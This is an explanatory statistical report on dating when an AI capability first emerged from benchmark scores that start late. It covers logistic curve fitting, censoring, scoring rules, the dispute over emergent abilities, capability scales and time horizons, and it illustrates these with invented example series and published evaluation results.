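# Estimating when an AI capability first emerged from benchmark scores that begin late

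## What is being estimated, and why the early scores are missing

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers report the share of tasks each new model gets right, which gives a record of how a capability has grown. This record often starts late. By the time a team publishes a benchmark, the best models can frequently do a good part of it, and there are no scores from the period when the skill first appeared. Anyone who wants to know when the skill began has to work backward from the later scores.

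Suppose a team publishes a benchmark on 1 January 2025, and the best model available that day scores 40%. The best score then rises to 51% in April, 62% in July, 72% in October and 80% on 1 January 2026. (These numbers are invented for illustration, here and throughout the report.) We want to know when models first began to have the skill. The five scores form a frontier series, meaning the best score any model has reached by each date, but none of them comes from near the time the skill first emerged.

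Something close to this happened in 2026 with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a whole command-line program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built it with METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own. METR announced preliminary results on 10 April (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*), and *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) covered the full release in late July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. We can infer from that score that models could by then rebuild many programs, but not when a model first rebuilt one.

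Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples) that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page describes leaderboard runs with 10 billion tokens (word fragments) and seven days per attempt, whereas many coding benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 of computing. Under a $10 cap, the same model would presumably fail most of the long tasks and appear to lack the skill. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed just one placeholder character in a system prompt, and one model's score rose from 58.2% to 83.9% on the same questions.

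The starting date determines the warning time, the interval between the first faint signs of a capability and the point where it is strong enough to matter. If the invented skill is dangerous and becomes a practical worry at 40%, people may have had six months or three years to see it coming, and we can't tell which from the published scores. The date also shows whether the evaluation came too late to be useful for monitoring. It matters for forecasting too, since a rise from 1% to 40% in six months suggests something quite different about next year's models than the same rise over three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability scale, partly to detect sudden accelerations. In simulations on synthetic data, they could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But detecting an acceleration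 requires an earlier rate to compare against, and a benchmark that starts late provides little data on that rate.

### The logistic curve and its onset date

Benchmark scores tend to trace a rough S over time: flat near the bottom, steep in the middle, flat again near the top. The usual formula for such a shape is the logistic curve,

p(t) = L / (1 + exp(−r(t − m))),

where p(t) is the expected score at time t. L is the ceiling, the highest score the curve can approach, which may lie below 100% if some questions are faulty. The midpoint m is the date on which the score reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate. (The formula assumes that a model without the skill scores zero, which fails for multiple-choice tests.)

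*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes the same curve as a process in which the score p grows at a speed proportional to both its current level and the fraction of the ceiling L not yet reached, or p′ = r · p · (1 − p/L). While p is small, the last factor is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential and the score multiplies by about exp(r) each year. Growth slows as the score approaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of success follow a straight line over time with slope r: ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − m).

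The curve never touches zero. It has no first day, and a date for the start exists only once somebody picks a threshold c, above zero and below the ceiling. Setting p(t) = c and solving for t takes three steps:

1. L = c · (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))
2. exp(−r(t − m)) = (L − c)/c
3. t = m − (1/r) · ln((L − c)/c)

The last line is the onset date. A curve with L = 100%, r = 1.8 per year and m in late March 2025 matches all five invented scores to the nearest percentage point. For c = 1%, the logarithm is ln 99, about 4.60, and dividing by 1.8 gives 2.55 years. Onset is therefore 2.55 years before the midpoint, in early September 2022, about 28 months before the benchmark existed. This date is extrapolated from the curve rather than observed, and other curves also run close to those five points.

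### Four meanings of "first emerged"

The low-threshold crossing just computed is only one thing people may mean by an ability's emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the definition academics use most, among several competitors. This definition is based on model size, so it doesn't give a date. Wei and colleagues add that the size at which an ability first appears can vary. For instance, better training data can lower it.

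A stricter reading of "first" looks for the earliest model that can succeed at all when testers try very hard. This matters to anyone worried about misuse, but the answer depends on how hard the testers try. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, the ability to add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers, when prompted with a few examples, first appeared in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When researchers instead fine-tuned models to write out intermediate steps, the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, less than one four-thousandth of that size. It is debatable whether the fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught one. Either way, extra effort can only move the date of first success earlier, and there is no obvious point at which to stop trying.

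Others mean a break in a trend, when a flat line turns upward. Scores that begin after the break cannot show it. Whether a break exists can depend on the scale of the plot. The invented curve bends most sharply upward at a score of about 21%, but its log-odds form a straight line. It can also depend on what researchers measure. On six tasks where accuracy stayed near chance for small models and then jumped, Wei and colleagues found that cross-entropy loss, a measure of how much probability a model gives to the right answer, had been improving all along.

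The midpoint is the easiest of the four to locate in a series that begins late, because scores often exist on both sides of it. But it comes far too late to date the beginning of a skill. Ho and colleagues use the midpoint to define a benchmark's difficulty as the capability level at which a model scores 50%.

These can be far apart. In the invented example, a team might later heavily fine-tune a model released in November 2021 and get a single correct answer.

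| Meaning of "first emerged" | Date in the invented example |
| --- | --- |
| First success under strong elicitation | November 2021 |
| Expected score crosses 1% | early September 2022 |
| Sharpest upward bend on a percentage plot | end of June 2024 |
| Midpoint of the curve | late March 2025 |

The dates in the first and last rows are more than three years apart, though the facts are not in dispute. From here on, "onset date" means the threshold crossing, which is the date when the expected score of the best available model passes 1%, unless another threshold is given. The 1% threshold is a convention, but it is useful because anyone can state it, recompute it and argue about it. Choosing 10% would move the onset in the invented example to early January 2024, and 0.1% would move it to May 2021.

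An onset date also applies only to a particular benchmark under particular test conditions, which a broad name for the skill can obscure. ProgramBench and MirrorCode both ask models to rebuild real software from scratch. According to the summary of Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with ProgramBench's creator John Yang, every frontier model scored 0% when ProgramBench launched, and the first task was solved a week later. Both benchmarks test "rebuilding software", yet MirrorCode was more than half solved within months of that first ProgramBench success.

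### Training, release and test dates

Each score can be dated by when the model finished training, when it was released, or when it was tested on the benchmark, which may be years after release. Plotting scores by test date would make an old model's abilities look recent. Training dates would come closest to when the skill first existed anywhere, but outsiders seldom know them.

The release date is the practical choice, so "best available model" in the definition of onset means the best model released so far. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, similarly defines the frontier on any day as the model with the highest rating on Epoch AI's combined capability index among those the public or paying customers could use that day. The drawback is that a developer may have had the capability in-house for months before the onset date. The best available model also changes only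 on release days, so the real frontier moves in steps, and the smooth curve is an approximation to it.

Even release dates can be wrong. *Small models, big threats* (2026) dates openly shared models by the first upload of a configuration file to their online repository. If a developer later replaced the model in that repository with a better one, the method would attach the better score to the older date, though according to the paper, developers would more likely release such a revision separately. Economists may want another date. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) gives each stage of AI both a release date and an "inflection date", when people began to use it widely at work. The inflection date measures adoption, which can lag far behind capability.

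### Truncation and censoring

Early scores can be absent in two ways, and statisticians keep them apart because they carry different amounts of information.

Left truncation means that nobody recorded anything before a certain date. The invented benchmark, for example, did not exist in 2023, so models from that year have no scores on it.

Left censoring means that somebody ran the test, but the true value was too low for the test to detect. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models that would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Scores of zero can't distinguish the two models, but they still put an upper limit on the true score of each. If a model has a 1% chance on each of 100 independent questions, it will get none right about 37% of the time, so a zero on 100 questions is weak evidence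 that onset has not yet happened. On 300 questions the same model would score zero only about 5% of the time, so a zero there is fairly good evidence that the true score was under 1%.

A censored score helps to place the onset date, but a truncated period provides no information about it. Truncation in benchmark data also tends to be related to the onset itself. A series begins when somebody finds the capability worth measuring, often because models have started to show it.

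### Why nobody has the early scores

Early scores are sometimes missing because nobody thought to test for the capability. Language models pick up skills that no one set out to train, and Wei and colleagues remark that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks that models can perform from a prompt. But BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, included dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance, so those tasks have scores from before onset.

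More often the gap follows from how people design benchmarks. As Ho and colleagues point out, a test cannot rank models if they all score zero or all score 100%. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) states the requirement as tasks that current frontier models "cannot reliably solve", which they may still solve occasionally. Huang and colleagues applied this idea when selecting questions about everyday life in Taiwan. From 2,665 candidates, they kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven current models got wrong, and those seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the questions that remained. Within six weeks the best models had passed the top of that range, and the highest score stood at 91.6%. The benchmark's recorded scores therefore cover only roughly the upper half of the curve.

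Many builders aim for low scores at launch, and some of their benchmarks probably do catch the start of a capability. But in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 describes how filtering questions can produce a low first score. If a model answers 70% of a pool of questions correctly and the builders publish only the 30% it missed, the benchmark launches at 0%. If errors were pure chance, another model of exactly the same ability would then score 70% on it. Errors are not pure chance, as shash42 says, so the true effect is smaller. Still, a zero produced this way is no evidence that the skill had yet to appear, and the jump that follows is partly an artefact of the filtering.

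Models also improve while a benchmark is being built. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's lead developer, says in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that he had planned a really hard test, but that by its release models could solve many of the tasks from the project's early phase. A METR employee, in a reply quoted in the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, describes METR's suite as partly saturated during development. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recalls in the same podcast that it used to be "too easy" to make a benchmark that started at zero. If he is right, series that begin late are becoming more common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, which also leaves less time to record any part of the curve.

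The last obstacle is that the gap can be hard to fill later, because developers retire old models from their online services. If a company never published a retired model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), outsiders can no longer test it. Models with published weights can still be tested, so part of the missing record is recoverable, but the models that can't be tested may include the ones that led the field when the skill began.

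## How benchmark scores become a series that a curve can be fitted to

A benchmark run yields a list of right and wrong answers. To fit a curve, analysts must first turn several of these lists into a dated series, and how they do this can shift the estimated onset by months.

### Taking out the guesses

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right. This is the floor, g. The logistic formula assumes a floor of zero, so the guesses have to come out first. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share q of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

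s = g + (1 − g) · q,

and solving for q gives

q = (s − g) / (1 − g).

Random guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test, so a raw score of 40% means real skill of 0.15/0.75, or 20%. The invented benchmark takes written answers and has a floor of zero, so its scores can stay as they are.

Real models rarely guess at random. A model that can rule out an implausible option scores above 25% without knowing any answers, but it can score below 25% if it tends to pick plausible wrong options, which makes q negative. Rounding negative values up to zero would bias the early scores upward. Fitting the raw counts with a curve that includes the floor g is safer: p(t) = g + (L − g) / (1 + exp(−r(t − m))).

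### How far chance can move a score

If a model has the same probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the invented benchmark has 100 questions, its first score of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

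A short test dates the bottom of the curve much less precisely than the middle. On the log-odds scale, where a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling is a straight line, the standard error for a score of p on n questions is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 questions, that is 0.2 near the midpoint and 1.0 at a score of 1%. Dividing by the invented growth rate of 1.8 per year converts these errors to about 1.3 months at the midpoint and almost 7 months at 1%.

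Very low success rates are also hard to detect. A model with a 1% success rate often gets nothing right on 100 questions, and a tester needs about 300 questions to be fairly sure of seeing a success.

Guessing makes low levels of skill much harder to detect, because a model with no skill also gets some answers right. With a 25% guessing floor, 1% of real skill raises the expected score from 25% to 25.75%. The test needs roughly 13,000 questions for that 0.75-point gap to equal two standard errors. A model with exactly 1% skill would still score above that margin only half the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 27,000 questions. A 10% threshold needs only about 130 questions by the same two-standard-error criterion. Nobody could directly observe a 1% onset date on a multiple-choice test of ordinary length, so 10% is a more sensible threshold.

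These figures all assume independent answers, but repeated attempts at one task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's records of AI models attempting 228 software tasks, often several times each. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeats would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. A score of zero from ten attempts at each of 30 tasks is therefore weaker evidence than a score of zero from 300 different tasks.

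### What a zero is worth

The likelihood of a curve is the probability of getting the observed scores if that curve were true, and fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve with the highest likelihood. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each tested model. For a model with k right answers out of n, the factor is proportional to p(t)^k · (1 − p(t))^(n − k), where p(t) is the curve's value on the model's release date. When k is zero, this reduces to (1 − p(t))^n, which shrinks as p(t) rises, so a score of zero lowers the likelihood of any curve that is already high on that date.

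Suppose someone later runs the best model of 1 January 2024 on the invented benchmark, and it fails all 100 questions. The curve from the previous section puts the score on that date at about 10%, so a zero would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000. The fit would have to move to a steeper curve with a later onset. If the tester instead recorded the zero as "no data", the curve would not change, and the estimated onset would still be September 2022. People who work with log-odds are easily tempted to do this, because the log-odds of a zero score is minus infinity and can't be plotted.

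A study of tumour growth shows how much the handling of missing measurements can matter. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (Porthiyas, Nussey and colleagues, 2023) uses data from ten mice that had each received a million cancer cells, so the researchers knew that the tumours started at about 1 cubic millimetre. On the fifth day only two of the ten tumours were big enough to measure. Leaving out the other eight makes the early part of the curve depend on the two largest tumours. Late measurements were missing too, because the experimenters put mice down once their tumours reached 1,500 cubic millimetres.

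The researchers kept the missing values in the likelihood. For each tumour that could not be measured, they included the probability, under the curve being tried, that a tumour's volume on that day would fall outside the measurable range. With a logistic curve, the best estimate of the starting volume fell from about 10 cubic millimetres to about 4.5. With a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises quickly and levels off slowly, it fell from about 5 to about 1.5. Both estimates moved toward the true value, and the estimated ceiling rose.

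Dropping zeros from benchmark data should have the same effect as dropping small tumours, making the early curve too high and the estimated onset date too early. Benchmarks are easier to handle because the binomial formula needs only the number of questions, whereas Porthiyas and colleagues had to estimate the smallest tumour that calipers could detect. But a zero should be included only if the model really failed the questions. If an old model scored zero because the grading program couldn't read the format of its answers, including that score would make the estimated onset date too late.

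### All models or only the best

Developers release many small or cheap models that were never meant to lead. A curve through all of them describes the typical release, which trails the best one. Onset, as defined here, concerns the best available model, so the curve should be fitted to the frontier series. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise fits its trend for hacking tasks only to the most capable models at each point in time. This leaves few data points, so AISI also checked how much the trend depended on any one of them. The estimated doubling time was 4.7 months with every model included, and between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was removed.

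The frontier series has its own upward bias, because the top score at any time tends to come from a model that was both good and lucky. Suppose five developers release models that each have a true success rate of 40% on the 100 questions, with independent chance errors. Their scores average 40%, but the highest of the five averages nearly 46%. A running maximum then keeps that lucky score as the record until another model beats it.

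Keeping only the best score causes a larger error at the bottom of the curve. If the five models have a true rate of 1%, the best of them scores 2.2% on average. At the invented growth rate, that error equals more than five months of apparent progress, compared with about a month and a half when the true rate is 40%. Anyone who tests a batch of old models and keeps the best result will therefore tend to date onset too early.

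The upward bias in record scores is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores. A simple remedy is to retest the record-holder and use only the new score, since the luck that helped it set the record doesn't carry over. Each model should also enter the fit only once, on its release date, because repeating an unbeaten record every month makes the series look longer without adding data.

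Test conditions must also stay the same throughout the series, so AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that scores under this cap underestimate what recent models can do.

### The scoring rule moves the onset date

The same attempts can produce very different series depending on what counts as success. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores zero if only full takeovers count, but it completed 16 steps on average.

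| Scoring rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | 0% | 30% |
| Average share of steps completed | 50% | 69% |

The capability appears to begin with Mythos Preview if only full completions count. If individual steps count, the previous best model was already halfway, so the 1% crossing must be much earlier. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses an intermediate scale, grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones and scoring those. A defender worried about complete takeovers would want the date for full completion, but steps are better for early warning because that series starts rising sooner.

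Converting one scale into the other requires strong assumptions. If every step were equally hard and a model stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and the model would complete every step in about 22% of attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts. Under these assumptions, that would happen about 9% of the time, so it could be bad luck, or the later steps could be harder than the early ones.

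With only ten attempts, chance can also change the score considerably. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. If two versions were equally capable and each succeeded about half the time, their scores would still differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version was probably stronger, because it also completed a second network that no model had finished before. Both versions have the same product name, so each score in the series needs to be labelled with the version that produced it.

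### The dispute over sudden emergence

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how they are scored. Wei and colleagues reported several sudden jumps, including one on a set of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication problems, where GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggested that strict scoring might be hiding gradual gains, but they considered this at best a partial explanation because similar jumps appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be right in every character.

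A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring was the main cause. Their reasoning starts from an answer that is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, that gives:

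| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 1% |
| 63% | 10% |
| 90% | 59% |

A model can get 40% of digits right while just reaching the 1% threshold for whole answers. Steady improvement per digit therefore appears in whole-answer scores as a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems by counting wrong tokens instead of grading whole answers, and the jumps in performance became smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance, which earlier tests had too few questions to show. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and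 multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives partial credit.

Later papers disputed how widely this argument applies. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models assigned to the correct choice on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so that small gains would show up. Performance still began to rise only once the training loss (the model's average error at predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seed and found that their results formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists tasks that still show jumps under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticizes the numerical test for emergence used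 in the BIG-Bench analysis. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5 on that test, far below the cutoff of 100, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Gentler metrics also have a practical problem. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance, the count of wrong tokens that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact matches. The p^L formula is also limited because errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on long repetitive tasks, earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, and accuracy can drop sharply beyond a certain length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)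 still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem right about the arithmetic tasks. Their result with longer tests matters most for dating a capability, because it shows that a zero on a short test can hide a small, real ability. The later work makes it unsafe to assume that every capability rises smoothly once the metric is fine enough. Most of these studies plot performance against model size or training loss, so they don't give calendar dates. But a threshold in training loss would appear as a bend in scores plotted over time, and a series that starts late misses this kind of bend.

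### Putting models and benchmarks on one line

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI points out that models now pass through the informative middle of a test so quickly that long-run trends are hard to see. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way to join tests together: it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item from the same set of results. Ho and colleagues treat whole benchmarks as the items. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

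score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b a slope that is larger when the tasks on the benchmark are closer together in difficulty. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

If the capability of the best available model rises by a steady v units per year, its expected score on benchmark b is σ(α_b · v · (t − m)), where m is now the date on which capability reaches D_b. This is the logistic curve from the previous section, with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate r = α_b · v. The growth rate therefore depends on both general progress (v) and how tightly the benchmark's tasks cluster (α_b). Scores on two benchmarks can rise at different speeds in the same year solely because their tasks cluster differently.

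The slope matters most at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high setting, at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.65, GPT-5 would score 50% whatever the slope, but GPT-4 would score 11% with a slope of 2 and 1.5% with a slope of 4. An analyst can take the slope from outside evidence, but any error in it will carry over to the estimated onset date.

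The equation has no term for a guessing floor, so a weak model's 25% on a four-option test counts as skill unless the score is corrected first. It also reduces each AI model to one number for general capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation still accounted for about 71% of the variation on average. For any one skill, though, a model's own scores on that skill are better evidence than its general capability.

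### Time horizons

METR's scale uses human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR typically has several software engineers attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model j:

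ln(p / (1 − p)) = a_j − b_j · log₂(T),

where T is the human time and p the model's chance of success. Setting p to one half gives log₂(T) = a_j/b_j, and that T is the horizon. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. A horizon applies only to tasks like those tested. AISI's version for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given the token cap and tasks similar to the ones in its suite.

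On this scale, the success rate on tasks of a given length also follows a logistic curve over time if horizons double at a steady pace and b is the same for all models. The curve's growth rate is b times the number of doublings per year. Dating the onset again requires a threshold. For example, the onset could be the day the best model's success rate on one-hour tasks passes 1%.

AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the data put almost no upper limit on its time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. Overall they are, but between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts difficulty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The link can be even weaker outside software.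 Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

### Do these scales need a natural unit?

Both scales are often criticized for having arbitrary units. Ho and colleagues have to set the zero point and the size of the unit by hand, by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. A more serious problem is that the spacing between capability values is also arbitrary. We could replace every capability C with exp(C), rewrite the equation to match, and get the same ranking and the same predicted scores, but steady progress on the old scale would be accelerating progress on the new one. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found means that equal multiples of human time need not be equal gains in ability either, even though minutes look like a more natural unit.

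A scale can be useful without a natural unit. Ho and colleagues suggest expressing differences in terms of familiar models. For instance, o1-mini is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. They also found that their capability scores correlate closely with METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85 on a log scale). Neither method uses release dates in the fit, so the fit does not build in the steady trends that appear when researchers plot the results against time.

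When a benchmark has scores on both sides of the threshold, the choice of capability scale doesn't affect the onset date, because the day a model first passes 1% is the same on any scale. The choice does matter when the scores begin late. Estimating a date before the first score requires assuming that capability rose in a straight line on some particular scale, and a different scale gives a different date.

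## Why late scores leave the start and speed of growth uncertain

If benchmark scores begin late, estimating when a capability first emerged requires assuming how it grew before the first test. Collecting more scores from the top of the curve or using longer tests does not remove this need.

To see why, let y be the expected score of the best available model, and suppose that it rises at a speed g(y) that depends on its current level: dy/dt = g(y). Turned around, this gives dt = dy/g(y), the time the score takes to rise by a small amount dy. Adding up these small times from the onset threshold c to the first observed score y₁ gives the time between onset and the first test:

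T = ∫ dy / g(y), taken from y = c to y = y₁.

Sandberg and colleagues use the same integral to prove that growth rules of a certain kind always produce S-curves.

This integral uses g only at scores between c and y₁, and a late series has no scores in that range. The series shows how fast the score was rising at, for example, 40%, 60% or 90%, so it determines g only above y₁. Two histories with the same g above y₁ will produce identical scores from the first test onward, even if their values of T are very different. For example, T is practically zero if a single release took the best score from under 1% to 40% in a day, but more than six years if the score stayed at 2% for six years before rising quickly.

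The equation is a simplification because it assumes that the speed of growth depends only on the current score. Budgets and research methods change, so a score of 10% might rise faster in one year than in another. Even more histories fit the same late scores if we allow for these changes.

### What perfect data would leave open

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, explain that parameters are structurally identifiable if different parameter values produce different probability distributions for the observations. Unlimited noise-free data would then fix the parameters exactly. Without an assumption about growth below y₁, many onset dates are compatible with exactly the same distribution of late scores, so the onset date is structurally unidentifiable.

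Practical identifiability concerns the noisy, limited data actually available. Simpson and Baker illustrate it with eleven simulated temperature readings from an object cooling from 180 °C. Their best-fit estimate of the surrounding temperature was 25.4 °C, although the true value was 20 °C. The likelihood still had a single clear peak, so the data confined that temperature to a limited range. When the likelihood is nearly flat, many values fit the data about equally well.

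Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) write in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* that more observations, less noise or knowledge from earlier studies can resolve a practical failure, but a structural failure may require a different model. To date an onset, an analyst therefore needs either scores from below y₁ or a model that relates the bottom of the curve to the top.

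Sandberg and colleagues give an exact example of structural failure with early scores instead of late ones. They write the growth speed as g(y) = k · H(y) · y, where y is the score, k is the relative growth rate when the score is close to zero, and H(y) is a damping factor that falls from 1 at the bottom to 0 at the ceiling. In one of their families of curves, H stays at 1 until the score reaches half the ceiling, so growth is purely exponential up to that point. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point would not determine the ceiling.

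Late data leave the early speed of growth as uncertain as the starting date, for a similar reason. The relative growth rate, k · H(y), approaches k as the score goes to zero, but late data show this rate only at high scores, so they don't determine k.

A mixed benchmark could easily behave this way. Suppose 10 of its 100 questions need only a quick lookup and the other 90 need long reasoning. If models can answer all ten easy questions by the time the benchmark launches, every later gain comes from the other 90. The later scores would look the same whether models first answered an easy question one year before launch or six. Sandberg and colleagues simulated comparable epidemics, in which 10% of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two epidemics with quite different settings had matching case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

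### What the logistic assumption adds

The invented series used so far covers only one year, so from here on we use a second invented benchmark with a longer record. It has 100 questions with written answers, so its floor is zero. The first test took place on 1 January 2024.

| Years since first test | Best score | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.75 |
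| 1.5 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.90 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 2.44 |

For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, an ordinary least-squares line through the log-odds gives

log-odds = −0.39 + 1.13 · t,

so the growth rate is about 1.13 per year. The fitted curve passes within one percentage point of all six scores. A score of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, and the line reaches that value at t = (−4.60 + 0.39)/1.13, or about −3.7. The estimated onset is therefore 3.7 years before the first test, in mid-April 2020. Giving more weight to the scores with smaller chance errors barely changes either number.

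The fit produces a date because the logistic formula fixes how the bottom of the curve relates to the top. With a ceiling of 100%, the formula's damping factor is H(y) = 1 − y, so relative growth at a score of 40% must be 60% of its starting value. The fitted curve has relative growth of 0.68 per year at that score, which implies a starting value of 1.13 per year.

Once someone has chosen the logistic formula, its parameters are structurally identifiable, even if the ceiling is unknown. Three perfect scores are enough, as Sandberg and colleagues note. If the scores p₁, p₂ and p₃ are equally spaced, with a gap of Δ years between them, the growth rate r follows from

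exp(−rΔ) = (1/p₂ − 1/p₃) / (1/p₁ − 1/p₂).

This works because the reciprocal of a logistic curve is a constant, 1/L, plus a term that decays exponentially at rate r. Once r is known, the same three scores give the ceiling L and then the onset date.

Small deviations in the scores can change the estimates considerably. In the example, the first, third and fifth scores (40%, 68% and 87%) give a growth rate of 1.16, a ceiling of 99.6% and an onset 3.6 years before the first test. The second, fourth and sixth (55%, 78% and 92%) give a growth rate of 1.01, an impossible ceiling of 102.5% and an onset 4.2 years before the first test. Scores on a 100-question test would normally scatter by several points, more than they do in this series.

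More flexible formulas can be identifiable too. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* examines a logistic equation with an extra exponent that lets early growth range from constant to exponential. Perfect records of new cases are enough to recover all of its parameters, including the exponent, but this result also holds only if the epidemic follows the equation.

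### What the assumption costs

Sandberg and colleagues warn that choosing a curve with identifiable parameters produces only "spurious certainty" when the data carry no information about the missing part. They are writing about forecasts from early data, but the warning applies equally to dating an onset from late data. In the example, the fitted curve was rising by about 27 percentage points a year when it passed 40%. How long the score took to get from 1% to 40% depends on what happened before then, and the answer varies a lot between simple assumptions that all match that speed at 40%:

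| Assumed growth below 40% | Time from 1% to 40% |
| --- | --- |
| A steady 27 points a year | 1.4 years |
| The same logistic curve as above 40% | 3.7 years |
| A steady relative rate, nearly doubling every year | 5.4 years |

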